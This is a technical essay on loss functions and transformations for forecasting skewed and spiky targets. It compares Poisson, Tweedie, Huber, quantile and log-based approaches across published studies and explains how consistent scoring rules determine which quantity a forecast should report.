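Squared error with a log link targets the right quantity but is so unstable in the last two columns that its estimates are useless. The gamma deviance does well throughout, but its error rises to between 0.11 and 0.17 when the simulated values are rounded to whole numbers, while the Poisson error stays near 0.02.

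Logs perform better in the third column, where the standard deviation is proportional to the mean and the errors are lognormal. Least squares on log y then gives unbiased coefficients, with about a third of the Poisson method's standard error. A forecaster who has checked that the log residuals have a constant spread may therefore do better with a corrected log model.

On actual trade data, the log regression with separate effects for each exporter and importer gave an estimated effect of distance almost twice as large as the Poisson estimate. It also implied that a shared colonial history nearly doubles trade, while the Poisson estimates showed no such effect.

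Zeros in the data were the original motive for the Poisson method. In their review, *The Log of Gravity at 15* (2021), Santos Silva and Tenreyro report that dropping the zeros hardly changes the Poisson estimates, because pairs of countries with expected trade near zero have small residuals. The distortion from taking logs of the positive values turned out to matter more than the zeros. They also cite simulations in which the method performs well with a very high share of zeros. *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance* (2025) extends the argument to financial data.

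The log link can fail when a feature perfectly identifies some of the zeros. If a shop sells nothing on any day marked as a stock-take, the best coefficient for that marker is minus infinity, so no finite estimate exists. Current software detects such cases.

### Zeros and the choice of variance power

The Poisson and Tweedie deviances need no offset, because the model takes the logarithm of the forecast, which is always positive. For p between 1 and 2, there is also a distribution that produces exact zeros. *fable.intermittent* (2026), which presents software for series with many zeros, describes it as a sum of N gamma-distributed amounts, where N has a Poisson distribution. In a shop, N could be the number of customers and each amount the size of a purchase. No customers means no sales, and this happens with probability

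exp(−μ^(2−p)/(φ(2−p))),

where φ, the dispersion, scales the variance φμᵖ.

The forecaster has to choose p. *Zero-Inflated Tweedie Boosted Trees with CatBoost for Insurance Loss Analytics* (2024) notes that p is usually fixed at 1.5. Hunt estimates it from data by dividing a rainfall record into blocks and regressing the log of each block's variance on the log of its mean, which gives p as the slope. The estimate was 1.18 for five-minute totals at a gauge in Reading, England, and close to 2 for monthly totals in other datasets. For daily totals it ranged from 1.57 to 1.85, depending on the place and the data source. A value suited to daily data may therefore be wrong for weekly or hourly data.

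A poor choice of p makes estimates less precise. Because real models of the mean are imperfect, p also shifts the compromise between large and small observations, as in the promotion example. In More's tests on Amazon device sales, raising p from 1.1 to 1.9 changed one product line's 24-week bias from −0.34 to −2.28.

Hunt compared Tweedie deviance with root-mean-square error (RMSE) as the loss for two neural networks, each tested on August 2018. The first sharpened coarse rainfall maps around Beijing. Its average error in wet places was almost the same with either loss (0.410 for Tweedie and 0.415 for RMSE), but the Tweedie version detected 60% of the most extreme 1% of values, compared with 50% for the RMSE version. That measure ignores false alarms, so a model that forecast extremes too often would also score well. The second network forecast rain around Kolkata half an hour ahead, then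 used its own forecasts as input for later steps. Its error in wet places was 2% lower with Tweedie deviance at the first step and 16% lower at the fourth.

Hunt objects that squared error assumes normal errors. With skewed errors, squared error still targets the mean but estimates it less precisely, and a large dataset or good features can reduce that imprecision. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) trained two tree models on data from Zalando, an online fashion retailer, changing only the loss. The Tweedie model's sales error was just 1.8% lower than the other model's, and its error in the value of goods sold was slightly higher. The Tweedie model was still the better choice for setting prices, because in a simulation its more cautious forecasts came closer to the results.

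*Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* compares deviances with a log transform on workers' compensation claims. The score is the gamma deviance on claims held back from fitting, and lower is better:

| Model | Gamma deviance |
|---|---|
| Same forecast for every claim | 5.04 |
| Log regression, exponentiated | 11.8 |
| Log regression, corrected for bias | 3.83 |
| Poisson regression | 3.95 |
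| Gamma regression | 3.68 |
| Boosted trees, corrected for bias | 3.50 |

The uncorrected log regression scores worse than a constant forecast, although it separates large claims from small ones almost as well as the Poisson and gamma regressions do. Most of its excess error comes from forecasts at the wrong level, and once corrected, it beats the Poisson regression. The gamma regression has an advantage on this score because it minimises the same deviance in training, so the small gap between it and the corrected log regression isn't strong evidence for either.

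### Losses that limit the pull of a spike

Absolute error limits a spike's pull on the forecast, so the fit in the ten-day example is 10 whether the spike is 1,000 or 10,000. But the forecast that minimizes absolute error is the median, which is zero for any target that is zero more than half the time, such as daily sales of a product that sells once a week.

Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, gives errors above and below the forecast different weights. For a level τ, it is

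τ(y − x) when y is above the forecast x, and (1 − τ)(x − y) when y is below it.

The forecast that minimizes expected quantile loss is the τ-quantile, so a shop that accepts running out of stock on one day in ten would use τ = 0.9. The loss gradient from a spike is at most τ in size, however large the spike, but high quantiles depend on few observations. In the ten-day example, the best forecast is 10 at τ = 0.89 and 1,000 at τ = 0.91, while at τ = 0.9 every value from 10 to 1,000 has the same loss.

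Huber loss is a compromise between squared and absolute error, equal to (y − x)²/2 for errors up to a threshold a and a|y − x| − a²/2 for larger ones. A point's pull on the fit therefore grows with its error up to the threshold, then stays constant. In the ten-day example, the fit is 10 + a/9 for thresholds up to 891. A threshold of 90 gives 20, and a threshold of 891 gives the mean, 109. At any of these thresholds, making the spike larger doesn't change the fit, whereas the log-scale fit keeps rising.

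Taggart recounts why Australia's Bureau of Meteorology chose Huber loss to score temperature forecasts. Its staff judged that the public would prefer five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. They also judged that an error of 9°C followed by a perfect forecast was better than errors of 8°C and 4°C. Absolute error contradicts the first judgment and squared error contradicts the second, but Huber loss with a threshold of 3°C is consistent with both.

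Taggart calls the forecast that minimises Huber loss the Huber mean. It ignores how far outcomes lie beyond the threshold, so it needs no accurate model of the tail. For the exponential target with mean 100 and median 69.3, a threshold of 100 gives a Huber mean of 84.1. Over 30 days, these forecasts add up to about 2,524, short of the expected 3,000. The threshold is in the target's units, and an error of 100 is a spike for a product that sells 10 a day but routine for one that sells 1,000. A forecaster who pools products therefore has to scale either the target or the threshold for each one.

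### Forecasting a whole distribution

A forecaster who doesn't want to commit to the mean, the median or a quantile in advance can forecast the whole distribution and read off any of them later. *Deep Huber quantile regression networks* (Tyralis, Papacharalampous and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. The model can forecast the parameters of a chosen family of distributions, or many closely spaced quantiles without assuming a family.

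With a lognormal family, the model forecasts the centre and spread of log y for each day, so the normal-theory correction can differ from day to day. If the lognormal assumption is wrong, the forecast mean is wrong too, as it was for the exponential target in the previous section.

A Tweedie family also gives the probability of a zero, but only if the model estimates the dispersion φ. For a mean of 2 and p = 1.2, the probability of a zero is 11% when φ is 1 and 48% when φ is 3. The loss in common software leaves φ out, because a constant φ doesn't affect which mean fits best. *Forecasting intermittent time series with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood* (2025) notes that models trained this way return only point forecasts, including some that did well in M5, a retail forecasting competition. The paper's own probabilistic model produced less accurate forecasts when trained on an approximation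 with φ fixed at 1.

Predicting a set of quantiles avoids choosing a distribution family but doesn't specify the tails beyond the lowest and highest quantiles. The mean is the average of all the quantiles, so estimating it from a model that stops at the 99th percentile requires an assumption about the contribution of the top 1%. For the three targets from the first section, that contribution is 5.6% of the mean for the exponential, 7.1% for the lognormal and 10.7% for the Pareto. For conflict deaths pooled over all countries and months, it is nearly 75%.

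Past data often aren't enough to identify the correct tail. In two years of independent daily values (730 in all), the probability of seeing no value above 1,000 is 97% for the exponential target, 51% for the lognormal and 13% for the Pareto. A forecaster who sees no such value therefore can't rule out any of the three.

Taggart notes that changing the tail of a distribution generally changes its mean, but leaves a quantile the same unless the change reaches that quantile. A forecaster can therefore use a distribution with a doubtful tail to predict the median or the 90th percentile, but needs an accurate tail to predict the mean.

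## Whether taking logs improves accuracy in original units

Researchers test whether a transformation helps by fitting the same model with and without it, converting the forecasts back to original units and comparing the errors. The results vary widely. A log-like transformation cut the average error of electricity price forecasts in western Denmark by 16%, but taking logs raised the error of forecasts of weekly food sales at Walmart by about half. The data and the model explain part of the difference, but so does the error measure, which can favour a log model that has learned nothing extra.

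### What a lower error can mean

Most of these studies convert log forecasts back to original units without correcting for bias. The log model's forecast is then close to the median, whereas minimizing squared error on the original target gives a forecast of the mean. The two forecasts would score differently even if both were computed from the exact true distribution. The table shows how the error changes when a forecaster reports the median of a lognormal target instead of its mean.

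| Standard deviation of the logs | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1% lower | 1.0% higher |
| 0.5 | 3.0% lower | 2.4% higher |
| 1 | 10.9% lower | 4.4% higher |
| 2 | 30.1% lower | 0.7% higher |

In the last row, the squared error hardly changes because rare, enormous outcomes dominate it whatever the forecast. If a study finds that logs cut the absolute error by 3%, switching from forecasting the mean to forecasting the median could explain the whole gain. A lower squared error is stronger evidence of a better model, because uncorrected log forecasts estimate roughly the median, while the mean minimizes squared error.

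Percentage errors favour logs even more. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides each absolute error by the average of forecast and outcome. For a positive forecast x and outcome y, this ratio equals

2 tanh(|log y − log x| / 2),

so it depends only on the distance between the two in logs. Forecasting half the outcome and forecasting twice the outcome both give an error of 67%. When the log errors are symmetric around a single peak, the best forecast under sMAPE is the median, which is what an uncorrected log model estimates.

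Nuyts and Davis report both sMAPE and relative squared error for their ten public datasets, where relative squared error is the model's sum of squared errors divided by the sum from always forecasting the average outcome. They trained each model on a random half of the data, tested it on the other half, swapped the halves and repeated the procedure five times. This measures accuracy on unseen cases, but not on future ones.

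Taking logs lowered the median relative squared error by about 5% for lasso and ridge, the two linear regressions, and by 50% for the support vector model. It raised the median by 1% for boosted trees. Median sMAPE fell by 9% to 11% for the first three models and by 2% for the trees. The two measures often disagree on individual datasets, as these examples show:

| Dataset (skewness of the target) | Model | Relative squared error, without and with logs | sMAPE, without and with logs |
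|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of online news articles (34.0) | Ridge | 21.3, 21.7 | 77.3%, 57.1% |
| Servo mechanism (1.8) | Ridge | 1.26, 2.06 | 78.9%, 59.6% |
| Bike rentals (1.3) | Boosted trees | 0.21, 0.28 | 45.6%, 31.3% |
| Bike rentals (1.3) | Ridge | 1.58, 1.21 | 75.5%, 71.8% |
| Concrete strength (0.4) | Ridge | 0.68, 0.62 | 26.2%, 28.7% |

A few news articles get many more shares than the rest, so the mean is far above the median. A log model forecasts a share count near the median, which makes its percentage errors smaller for most articles. The most popular articles account for nearly all of the squared error, and the log model forecasts them no better. The squared error also varied so much between test halves (its standard deviation was 21 without logs and 17 with them) that the change from 21.3 to 21.7 is not meaningful.

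The results for boosted trees on the bike data are clearer, because the scores varied little between test halves. Taking logs cut the percentage error by 31% and raised the squared error by 37%. Trees don't need logs to fit a curved relationship, so the main effect was probably to move the forecasts from the mean towards the median. A smearing factor would have shown how much of the extra squared error came from bias, but Nuyts and Davis don't describe any correction. Concrete strength, by contrast, is only mildly skewed, so its mean and median are close, and logs can change the fit without much changing the quantity being forecast.

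The squared-error figures also look odd. Under the published formula, always forecasting the average outcome scores about 1, and a linear regression trained on thousands of bike records should almost never do worse. But ridge regression scores 1.58. Dividing by the spread of the forecasts instead of the outcomes would produce values like this and give better scores to models whose forecasts vary more. If that happened, some of the squared-error gains from logs may come from the measure rather than from better forecasts.

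Grivas and colleagues averaged their 24 hourly price forecasts into a daily price forecast, which traders can compare with the price of a next-day futures contract. They made no bias correction, so any underestimate shared by all the hours remains in the daily forecast. They used the inverse hyperbolic sine with every method they compared, so their results can't show whether the transformation helped.

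### When the spread doesn't grow with the level

Malla and Hu (2026), in *Do stationarity transformations improve time series forecasts?*, tested logs mostly on series whose spread doesn't grow in proportion to their level. They simulated 18 kinds of weekly series, each 220 weeks long, with 13 random versions of each kind. They combined ten treatments of the data, including no transformation, with five models and horizons of 4, 12 and 24 weeks, which gave 35,099 forecasts. The models were an autoregression, ARIMA (an autoregression with differencing and moving averages), exponential smoothing, a structural time-series model and boosted trees.

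Malla and Hu converted all forecasts back to original units and measured the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). This divides the mean absolute error by the average change from one week to the next in the training data, so that series of different sizes can be compared. Because it is an absolute error, it should favour uncorrected log forecasts if the target is right-skewed. Taking logs nevertheless raised the average error by 12%, from 1.98 to 2.23, and the Box–Cox transformation did equally badly. The damage was concentrated in certain kinds of series:

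| Kind of simulated series | No transformation | Logs | Box–Cox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trend, constant spread | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Fixed trend | 2.79 | 3.54 | 3.22 |
| Random walk | 2.46 | 2.61 | 2.93 |
| Sudden change in level or slope | 1.56 | 2.34 | 2.55 |
| Changing spread | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.45 |
| Changing spread with a trend | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.06 |

The trend results arise because the logs of a straight line form a curve that flattens as the series rises. A straight line fitted to those logs by least squares is too steep at the end. For example, one simulated series rises by 0.5 a week, apart from noise, and reaches 98 after 196 weeks of training data. It should be at 110 after another 24 weeks, but the line fitted to its logs forecasts about 225 after exponentiation. Models that start from the latest observation avoid most of this error, but if they continue a steady rise in logs,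 their forecasts still grow exponentially in the original units.

Malla and Hu's averages don't quite support their claim that variance-stabilising transformations were best or tied, by a small margin, on the series with changing spread. Removing a linear trend gave the lowest average error among the main treatments on both those series and the others, at 1.44 and 0.99, and logs were slightly worse than no transformation on both. Only one of the 18 simulated series has noise proportional to its level, and none is built around spikes. Several fluctuate around zero, so they need an offset before logs can be taken. The experiment is therefore good evidence against taking logs by default, but it provides little evidence about skewed, spiky targets.

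Logs also raised the average error on the same paper's nine real series, from 1.18 without a transformation to 1.62. Eight are weekly unit sales of food products at Walmart, from the M5 forecasting competition. Their average error was 0.89 without a transformation, and the published averages imply about 1.38 with logs. The ninth counts passengers at US airport security checkpoints. Logs made little difference to its error (3.56, against 3.50 without a transformation), while Box–Cox reduced it to 3.24.

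In More's tests on Amazon device sales, by contrast, logs usually beat fitting sales directly, even before any correction. Differences in set-up could explain the conflicting results. More trained models on many items at once, and logs kept the best-selling items from dominating the fit. Malla and Hu fitted each series separately, so no product could dominate another's fit. Most of their models also projected trends up to 24 weeks ahead, and exponentiating the forecasts magnifies errors in the trend. Eight products are too few to show which result is more typical of retail.

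Logs are better suited to economic series such as prices and output, which tend to grow by percentages. Britto (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Ergodicity Transformations in Time Series Analysis*, studied 245 quarterly series from a Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis database. For the 173 series that need differencing once, the database's recommended treatment is logs for 141 and no transformation besides differencing for the other 32.

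Britto compared these recommendations with two ways of estimating the Box–Cox parameter λ separately for each series. The standard method uses the values of the series, and Britto's alternative uses the changes from one quarter to the next. Both methods moved some series from logs towards milder powers, but the standard method did so much more often. Britto then used a model with three common factors to forecast one quarter ahead over the 48 quarters ending in September 2025.

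| MASE | Recommended treatment | Standard Box–Cox | Box–Cox on changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all 245 series | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| Median, all 245 series | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Average, 48 price series | 0.81 | 1.06 | 0.83 |
| Average, 13 balance-sheet series outside households | 1.53 | 1.29 | 1.26 |

The recommended treatment, mostly logs, did best overall, and the standard Box–Cox method did worst. So for most of these series, estimating a milder transformation from the data didn't improve on the conventional choice. Britto didn't test leaving the series untransformed, so the results don't show whether logs beat that option. The description of the test also doesn't specify whether the errors are in original units, which matters when each method uses its own scale.

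Britto cites a 2013 paper by Proietti and Lütkepohl as evidence that the Box–Cox transformation forecasts poorly, while Malla and Hu cite the same paper for the finding that it is useful for a large share of macroeconomic series. Both could be right if the transformation improves forecasts for many series but makes them much worse for others.

### Electricity prices

Electricity prices are closer to the spiky targets for which forecasters usually recommend logs. Because prices can be zero or negative, the main studies test log-like functions instead of the plain logarithm. Uniejewski and colleagues compared 16 transformations with untransformed prices in 12 markets. They forecast each hour of the next day using a 14-coefficient linear regression and a two-year training window. The test period was about four years for the 11 European markets and one year for the twelfth, which is probably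 American.

For each market, they calculated how much each option's error exceeded the best option's, then averaged these gaps over the 12 markets. The table shows the versions that standardise prices by the median and the MAD, except for the normal-quantile transformation, which needs no standardisation.

| Transformation | Average gap, mean absolute error | Average gap, root mean squared error |
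|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 9.5% |
| Clipping at three scale units | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| Logistic function | 7.4% | 14.3% |
| Inverse hyperbolic sine | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Mirror-log | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Normal-quantile | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Uniejewski and colleagues applied the inverse function without bias correction, which should have raised the squared error slightly by moving the forecast from the mean to the median. Instead, the squared error improved more than the absolute error, so the models must have forecast better, probably because spikes distorted their coefficients less. Functions with fixed bounds did poorly. The logistic function gave larger errors than no transformation on both measures, perhaps because it flattens large prices so strongly that small errors in the transformed forecast become large ones in euros.

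Gains varied greatly between markets. The inverse hyperbolic sine cut the absolute error in western Denmark from 6.20 to 5.20 euros per megawatt-hour. In Spain, it raised the error from 5.82 to 6.13, and the best of the 16 transformations only matched the untransformed error. *Day-ahead electricity price forecasting with high-dimensional structures*, written by two members of the same team, calls it reasonable to leave moderately spiky prices untransformed, such as those in the German and Austrian market. In the 12-market comparison, the normal-quantile transformation cut that market's error by about 4%, a modest gain that requires almost no extra work.

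These data end in 2016, before the energy crisis. Uniejewski repeated the exercise with data for Germany, Spain and France from 2015 to 2024, forecasting nearly six years from February 2019. The models are the large linear regression and the small neural network from the second section. The table shows the mean absolute error in euros per megawatt-hour with the longest training window, almost four years. For the tuned version of the inverse hyperbolic sine, Uniejewski tried ten values of the slope parameter c and, for each hour of the day, averaged up to three forecasts that had worked best together over the previous 56 days.

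| Model and market | No transformation | Inverse hyperbolic sine, standard | Inverse hyperbolic sine, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Germany | 16.07 | 15.57 | 13.97 |
| Linear, Spain | 10.18 | 11.54 | 10.06 |
| Linear, France | 14.37 | 14.32 | 13.18 |
| Neural network, Germany | 14.40 | 15.25 | 14.28 |
| Neural network, Spain | 10.64 | 11.00 | 10.56 |
| Neural network, France | 14.11 | 14.40 | 13.87 |

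The standard version, the strongest of the ten, raised the error in four of the six cases, by 13% for the linear model in Spain. Milder versions lowered it in all six. For the linear model, using the single best recent slope gave almost the same errors as averaging several, so most of the gain came from tuning the transformation rather than from averaging. The standard version probably overcorrects the spread of these prices, as logs did in the COVID-19 forecasts that Bosse and colleagues studied.

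Transformations reduced errors more when prices were volatile. The reductions were modest in 2019 and 2020 and much larger from 2021 on, when they reached 5 euros in Germany and 3 euros in France. They rarely exceeded 1.5 euros in Spain. Part of this pattern arises because errors in euros grow when prices rise, so even a constant percentage reduction would be larger in euros.

The scores are absolute errors, so an improvement could come from better forecasts or from a shift towards the median. Uniejewski and colleagues found larger gains in squared error on the earlier data, which suggests most of the improvement comes from better forecasts. Neither study included sales or conflict deaths, where many values are exactly zero and spikes mostly go in one direction.

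### Flexible models and exploding forecasts

The benefit also depends on what the model can already do. In *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026) tested 11 models on about 29,000 series from the M4 forecasting competition, most of them quarterly. They tried every combination of four steps: the Box–Cox transformation, first differencing, seasonal differencing and scaling to a common mean and spread. They reversed the steps before scoring the forecasts by MASE. The table shows seven of the models.

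| Model | No steps | Box–Cox only | Scaling only | Box–Cox and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 2.35 | 3.18 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.25 | 2.38 | 2.18 | 2.38 |
| Linear regression | 2.87 | 3.75 | 2.87 | 3.75 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 2.75 | 2.61 | 3.71 | 3.78 |
| N-BEATS (deep neural network) | 4.65 | 4.78 | 4.86 | 2.66 |
| PatchTST (transformer network) | 2.77 | 2.48 | 2.66 | 2.62 |
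| Chronos2-Synth (pre-trained on synthetic series) | 2.29 | 2.56 | 2.29 | 2.35 |

Applying Box–Cox to raw data lowered the error of five of the 11 models and raised that of the other six. On scaled data, it lowered the error of four, raised that of six and left one unchanged. Only two models, the deep networks PatchTST and TimesNet, had their lowest average error with a pipeline that included Box–Cox. Their best scores, 2.48 and 2.45, were worse than the 2.18 that plain exponential smoothing reached with scaling alone.

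These results concern ordinary business and economic series, many with trends and few with large spikes. They also don't fit the pattern of linear models gaining most, since Box–Cox made linear regression 31% less accurate here, while logs improved Nuyts and Davis's linear regressions. Those regressions predicted from separate features, such as the ingredients of concrete, whereas the M4 regression used only each series' past values. Its errors in the transformed data could grow as it forecast further ahead.

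With Box–Cox and first differencing, N-BEATS had an average error of about 10²⁴. With seasonal differencing as well, the average error of linear regression reached 10³⁷. Galindo Padilha and colleagues trace these errors to differencing series that didn't need it, which produced erratic forecasts that the inverse transformation then enlarged. A forecast that is too high by 1 in logs is too high by a factor of 2.7 in original units, and one that is too high by 10 in logs is too high by a factor of 22,000. A few series can therefore ruin an average over thousands. Forecasters who apply logs automatically to many series should cap the converted forecasts, for example at a multiple of the highest past value.

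Box–Cox does better far more often in the same study's breakdown by type of series. For ARIMA, the breakdown lists the pipeline with Box–Cox, first differencing and scaling as the best for both stationary and non-stationary series. Over the whole dataset, however, that pipeline has an error of 2.33, compared with 2.20 for the same pipeline without Box–Cox. A pipeline can't have the lowest average error in both groups and a higher average error overall, so the two tables must summarise the errors differently. It is therefore unclear how Box–Cox performs on a typical series once the worst failures are set aside.

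The benefit of a transformation also depends on the amount of training data. In Uniejewski's German results, the tuned inverse hyperbolic sine cut the neural network's error by 8.7% with 56 days of training data but by only 0.8% with nearly four years. With the same increase in data, the linear model's gain rose from 5.8% to 13.1%. This is probably because a neural network with plenty of data can learn to treat extreme prices differently, while the linear model needs the transformation to make calm years and crisis years more alike.

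### Choosing by recent errors

No transformation is best in every case, so a forecaster can test several on held-out data. Malla and Hu compared rules for choosing among their ten treatments. Picking the treatment with the lowest error on a held-out stretch gave an average error of 1.51, compared with 1.98 for never transforming and 1.79 for a rule based on statistical tests for trends. Some of this advantage may come from choosing and scoring treatments on the same data, because the selector used the shortest held-out horizon and the final weeks of each series also served as the test set. On the nine real series, the held-out stretch was too short for a reliable choice, and Malla and Hu recommend leaving short series untransformed by default.

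The choice of transformation also needs regular updating. Uniejewski compared a transformation chosen once, from the first 56 days, with one chosen again every day from the latest 56 days. For the linear model in Spain with the longest window, the fixed choice was a rank-based transformation, whose error over the next six years was 11.47, compared with 10.18 for untransformed prices and 9.87 for the daily choice. In Germany with a two-year window, the daily choice had an error of 13.84, compared with 14.83 for the fixed choice and 16.57 for no transformation. Averaging the best combination of up to three forecasts reduced the error to 13.63.

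Accuracy estimates based on choosing the best method in hindsight are far too optimistic. Galindo Padilha and colleagues report that picking the best of the 16 pipelines for each series in hindsight cuts errors by 27% to 87%, depending on the model. With 16 forecasts to choose from, one will often be close to the outcome by luck. In Uniejewski's results, choosing the best slope of the inverse hyperbolic sine in hindsight for every hour cut the linear model's error for Germany from 15.57 to 2.65, while choosing it from past errors, as a forecaster must, cut the error only to about 14.

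All of these selection methods used absolute errors, so they favour transformations whose forecasts are close to the median. A forecaster who needs means should correct each candidate's forecasts for bias before comparing squared errors or the errors of monthly totals. The transformation with the lowest daily absolute error may not be the best by those measures.

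## What scoring forecasts in logs rewards

Reporting the mean gives the lowest squared error on average, and reporting the median gives the lowest absolute error. Taking logs of both the forecast and the outcome before scoring can change the best number to report. For a right-skewed target, that number is lower than the mean, which matters to anyone who adds forecasts up or uses them to plan for large events.

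### Why the quantity has to come first

Write S(x, y) for the score of a forecast x when the outcome is y, with lower scores being better. In Gneiting's definition, S is consistent for a quantity T, such as the mean, if

E[S(T, y)] ≤ E[S(x, y)]

for every forecast x and every distribution of y under consideration. It is strictly consistent if no other forecast does equally well. The condition has to hold for every distribution. Absolute error is not consistent for the mean, even though the mean happens to minimise it when the distribution is symmetric.

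In Gneiting's simulation, a constant forecast of 0.05 had an absolute error of 0.96, slightly better than the true conditional mean's 0.97. The simulation also included a forecaster who always reported 5, and it used two other scores, one dividing the absolute error by the outcome and the other dividing it by the forecast.

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error ÷ outcome | Absolute error ÷ forecast |
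|---|---|---|---|---|
| True conditional mean | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Always 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Always 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Best report for each score | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Each of the two constant forecasts beats the informed forecaster on at least one score. The last row shows her results when she knows which score applies. She has the same knowledge in every column, but she reports the mean under squared error, 0.455 times the mean under absolute error, and 2.366 times the mean when the scorer divides by the forecast. When the scorer divides by the outcome, her best report is practically zero, which gives an error of 100% every day but avoids enormous percentage errors on days when the outcome is tiny.

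A ranking therefore reflects both how much forecasters know and whether they guessed which number the scorer wanted. Gneiting recommends telling them in advance either the score or the quantity to report. Forecasters who know the score can work out the best report, and if they are told the quantity instead, the organiser can pick a score that is consistent for it. Few businesses seem to do this. In three of the four surveys that Gneiting lists, the absolute percentage error was the most common measure, used by 44% to 52% of respondents.

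The first conflict forecasting competition had the same problem. One of its main scores, TADDA, added a penalty to the absolute error when the forecast change in deaths and the actual change pointed in opposite directions. A model that always forecast no change beat every entry on this score. Bracher and colleagues showed that forecasters can often improve their expected TADDA score by reporting a number closer to zero than they expect. For the skewed normal distribution in their example, the best number to report is 0.060, half the median.

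They then built a simple forecast distribution for each country from its last nine months of deaths and reported two numbers from it. The table shows average scores for 2017 to 2019 over forecasts two to seven months ahead.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the simple distribution | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Best TADDA report from the same distribution | 0.662 | 0.363 |
| Ensemble of the competition's organisers | 0.559 | 0.385 |
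| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |

The simple distribution nearly matches the ensemble on squared error and beats every other forecast on TADDA, but only if the forecaster takes a different number from it for each metric.

### Squared log error and the geometric mean

The formula from the first section that splits the expected squared error into two parts also works for logs:

E[(log y − log x)²] = Var(log y) + (E[log y] − log x)².

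The variance doesn't depend on the forecast x, and the second term is zero when x = exp(E[log y]), the geometric mean of y. The geometric mean is therefore the best forecast under squared log error.

Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions*, prove a general rule for scoring transformed values. If a score is consistent for some quantity and is applied to g(x) and g(y), where g is a one-to-one function, the best forecast is that quantity calculated for g(y) and converted back with the inverse of g. For logs with an offset a, squared error therefore gives exp(E[log(y + a)]) − a. Absolute error in logs still gives the median, which needs no correction when converted back.

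The table shows the expected scores of three forecasts of the exponential target with mean 100.

| Forecast | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean squared log error | Mean absolute error in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (mean) | 100 | 73.6 | 1.98 | 1.02 |
| 69.3 (median) | 104.6 | 69.3 | 1.69 | 0.97 |
| 56.1 (geometric mean) | 109 | 70.2 | 1.64 | 0.98 |

All three forecasters know the distribution exactly, and each has the best score in at least one column. On squared log error alone, the forecast of 100 scores about 20% worse than the forecast of 56.1, but anyone using the forecasts to order a month's stock would prefer 100.

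The penalty for reporting the mean depends on the spread of the logs. For a lognormal target whose logs have standard deviation σ, the lowest expected squared log error is σ², and reporting the mean adds σ⁴/4. That is an increase of 6% when σ is 0.5, 25% when it is 1 and 100% when it is 2.

Penalties of this size can give an uninformed forecaster a better score than an informed one, as in Gneiting's simulation. Suppose a product's daily sales are lognormal with σ = 1 around a level that varies from day to day, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in logs. A forecaster who knows each day's level and reports that day's mean has an expected squared log error of 1.25. One who doesn't know the daily levels and always reports the overall geometric mean scores 1.16. The informed forecaster could score 1.00 by reporting each day's geometric mean.

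Tyralis and Papacharalampous also study the score (xᵃ − yᵃ)², the squared difference between powers of the forecast x and the outcome y. For a lognormal target with log-mean μ and log-variance σ², the best forecast is exp(μ + aσ²/2). It rises with a, from the geometric mean as a approaches zero to the ordinary mean at a = 1 and beyond it for larger a. Fitting a model to squared river flows (a = 2) therefore favors forecasts above the mean, which helps explain why Thirel and colleagues found that hydrological models fitted this way simulate floods better.

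They checked the formula on 1,000 simulated values with μ = 0 and σ = 1.2. In theory the best forecasts are 1.43 for a = ½, 2.05 for a = 1 and 4.22 for a = 2, and minimising each score gave 1.51, 2.16 and 4.23. They then used each score to fit the same model of Melbourne house prices, based on floor area, to 4,399 houses and tested it on another 4,399. Each fit did best on the score it had minimised in training. The fits for a = ½ and a = 1 differed by about 1% on each other's scores. The fit for a = 2 was 7% worse than the best fit on ordinary squared error and 19% worse on the squared error of square roots.

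Tyralis and Papacharalampous conclude that the common practice of comparing models on several competing measures has no theoretical basis. This is too strong if the measures are all consistent for the same quantity, as squared error and the Poisson deviance are for the mean. But it is a fair criticism of tables that report both squared error and squared log error for a single set of point forecasts.

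### Why low forecasts win although underestimates cost more

According to *Metrics and scoring*, a page of scikit-learn's user guide, squared log error penalises underestimates more than overestimates. *Spatio-temporal stochastic graph-based learning for infectious disease forecasting* (2026) gives this property as a reason for training a neural network on root mean squared log error. The property seems to contradict the result that the best forecast lies below the mean.

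The table shows the squared log error in four cases.

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared log error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.48 |
| 150 | 100 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 150 | 0.16 |

According to the user guide, if the outcome is 100, a forecast of 50 gets three times the penalty of a forecast of 150. But forecasters choose their forecast without knowing the outcome. If they forecast 100, an outcome of 50 brings three times the penalty of an outcome of 150, so they risk a larger penalty from low outcomes.

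The score depends only on the ratio of forecast to outcome, which explains both comparisons. 50 and 100 differ by a factor of 2, while 100 and 150 differ by a factor of 1.5. The score is symmetric in ratios, so with an outcome of 100, forecasts of 50 and 200 both score 0.48.

In a right-skewed target, very low outcomes are also more common than very high ones. With a forecast of 100 for the exponential target, an outcome of 1 gives a squared log error of 21.2, and so does an outcome of 10,000. Sales fall below 1 on about one day in 100 and practically never reach 10,000. Days on which sales fall short of the forecast account for about 90% of its expected squared log error, but only 26% of its expected squared error. Lowering the forecast reduces the squared log error on those days.

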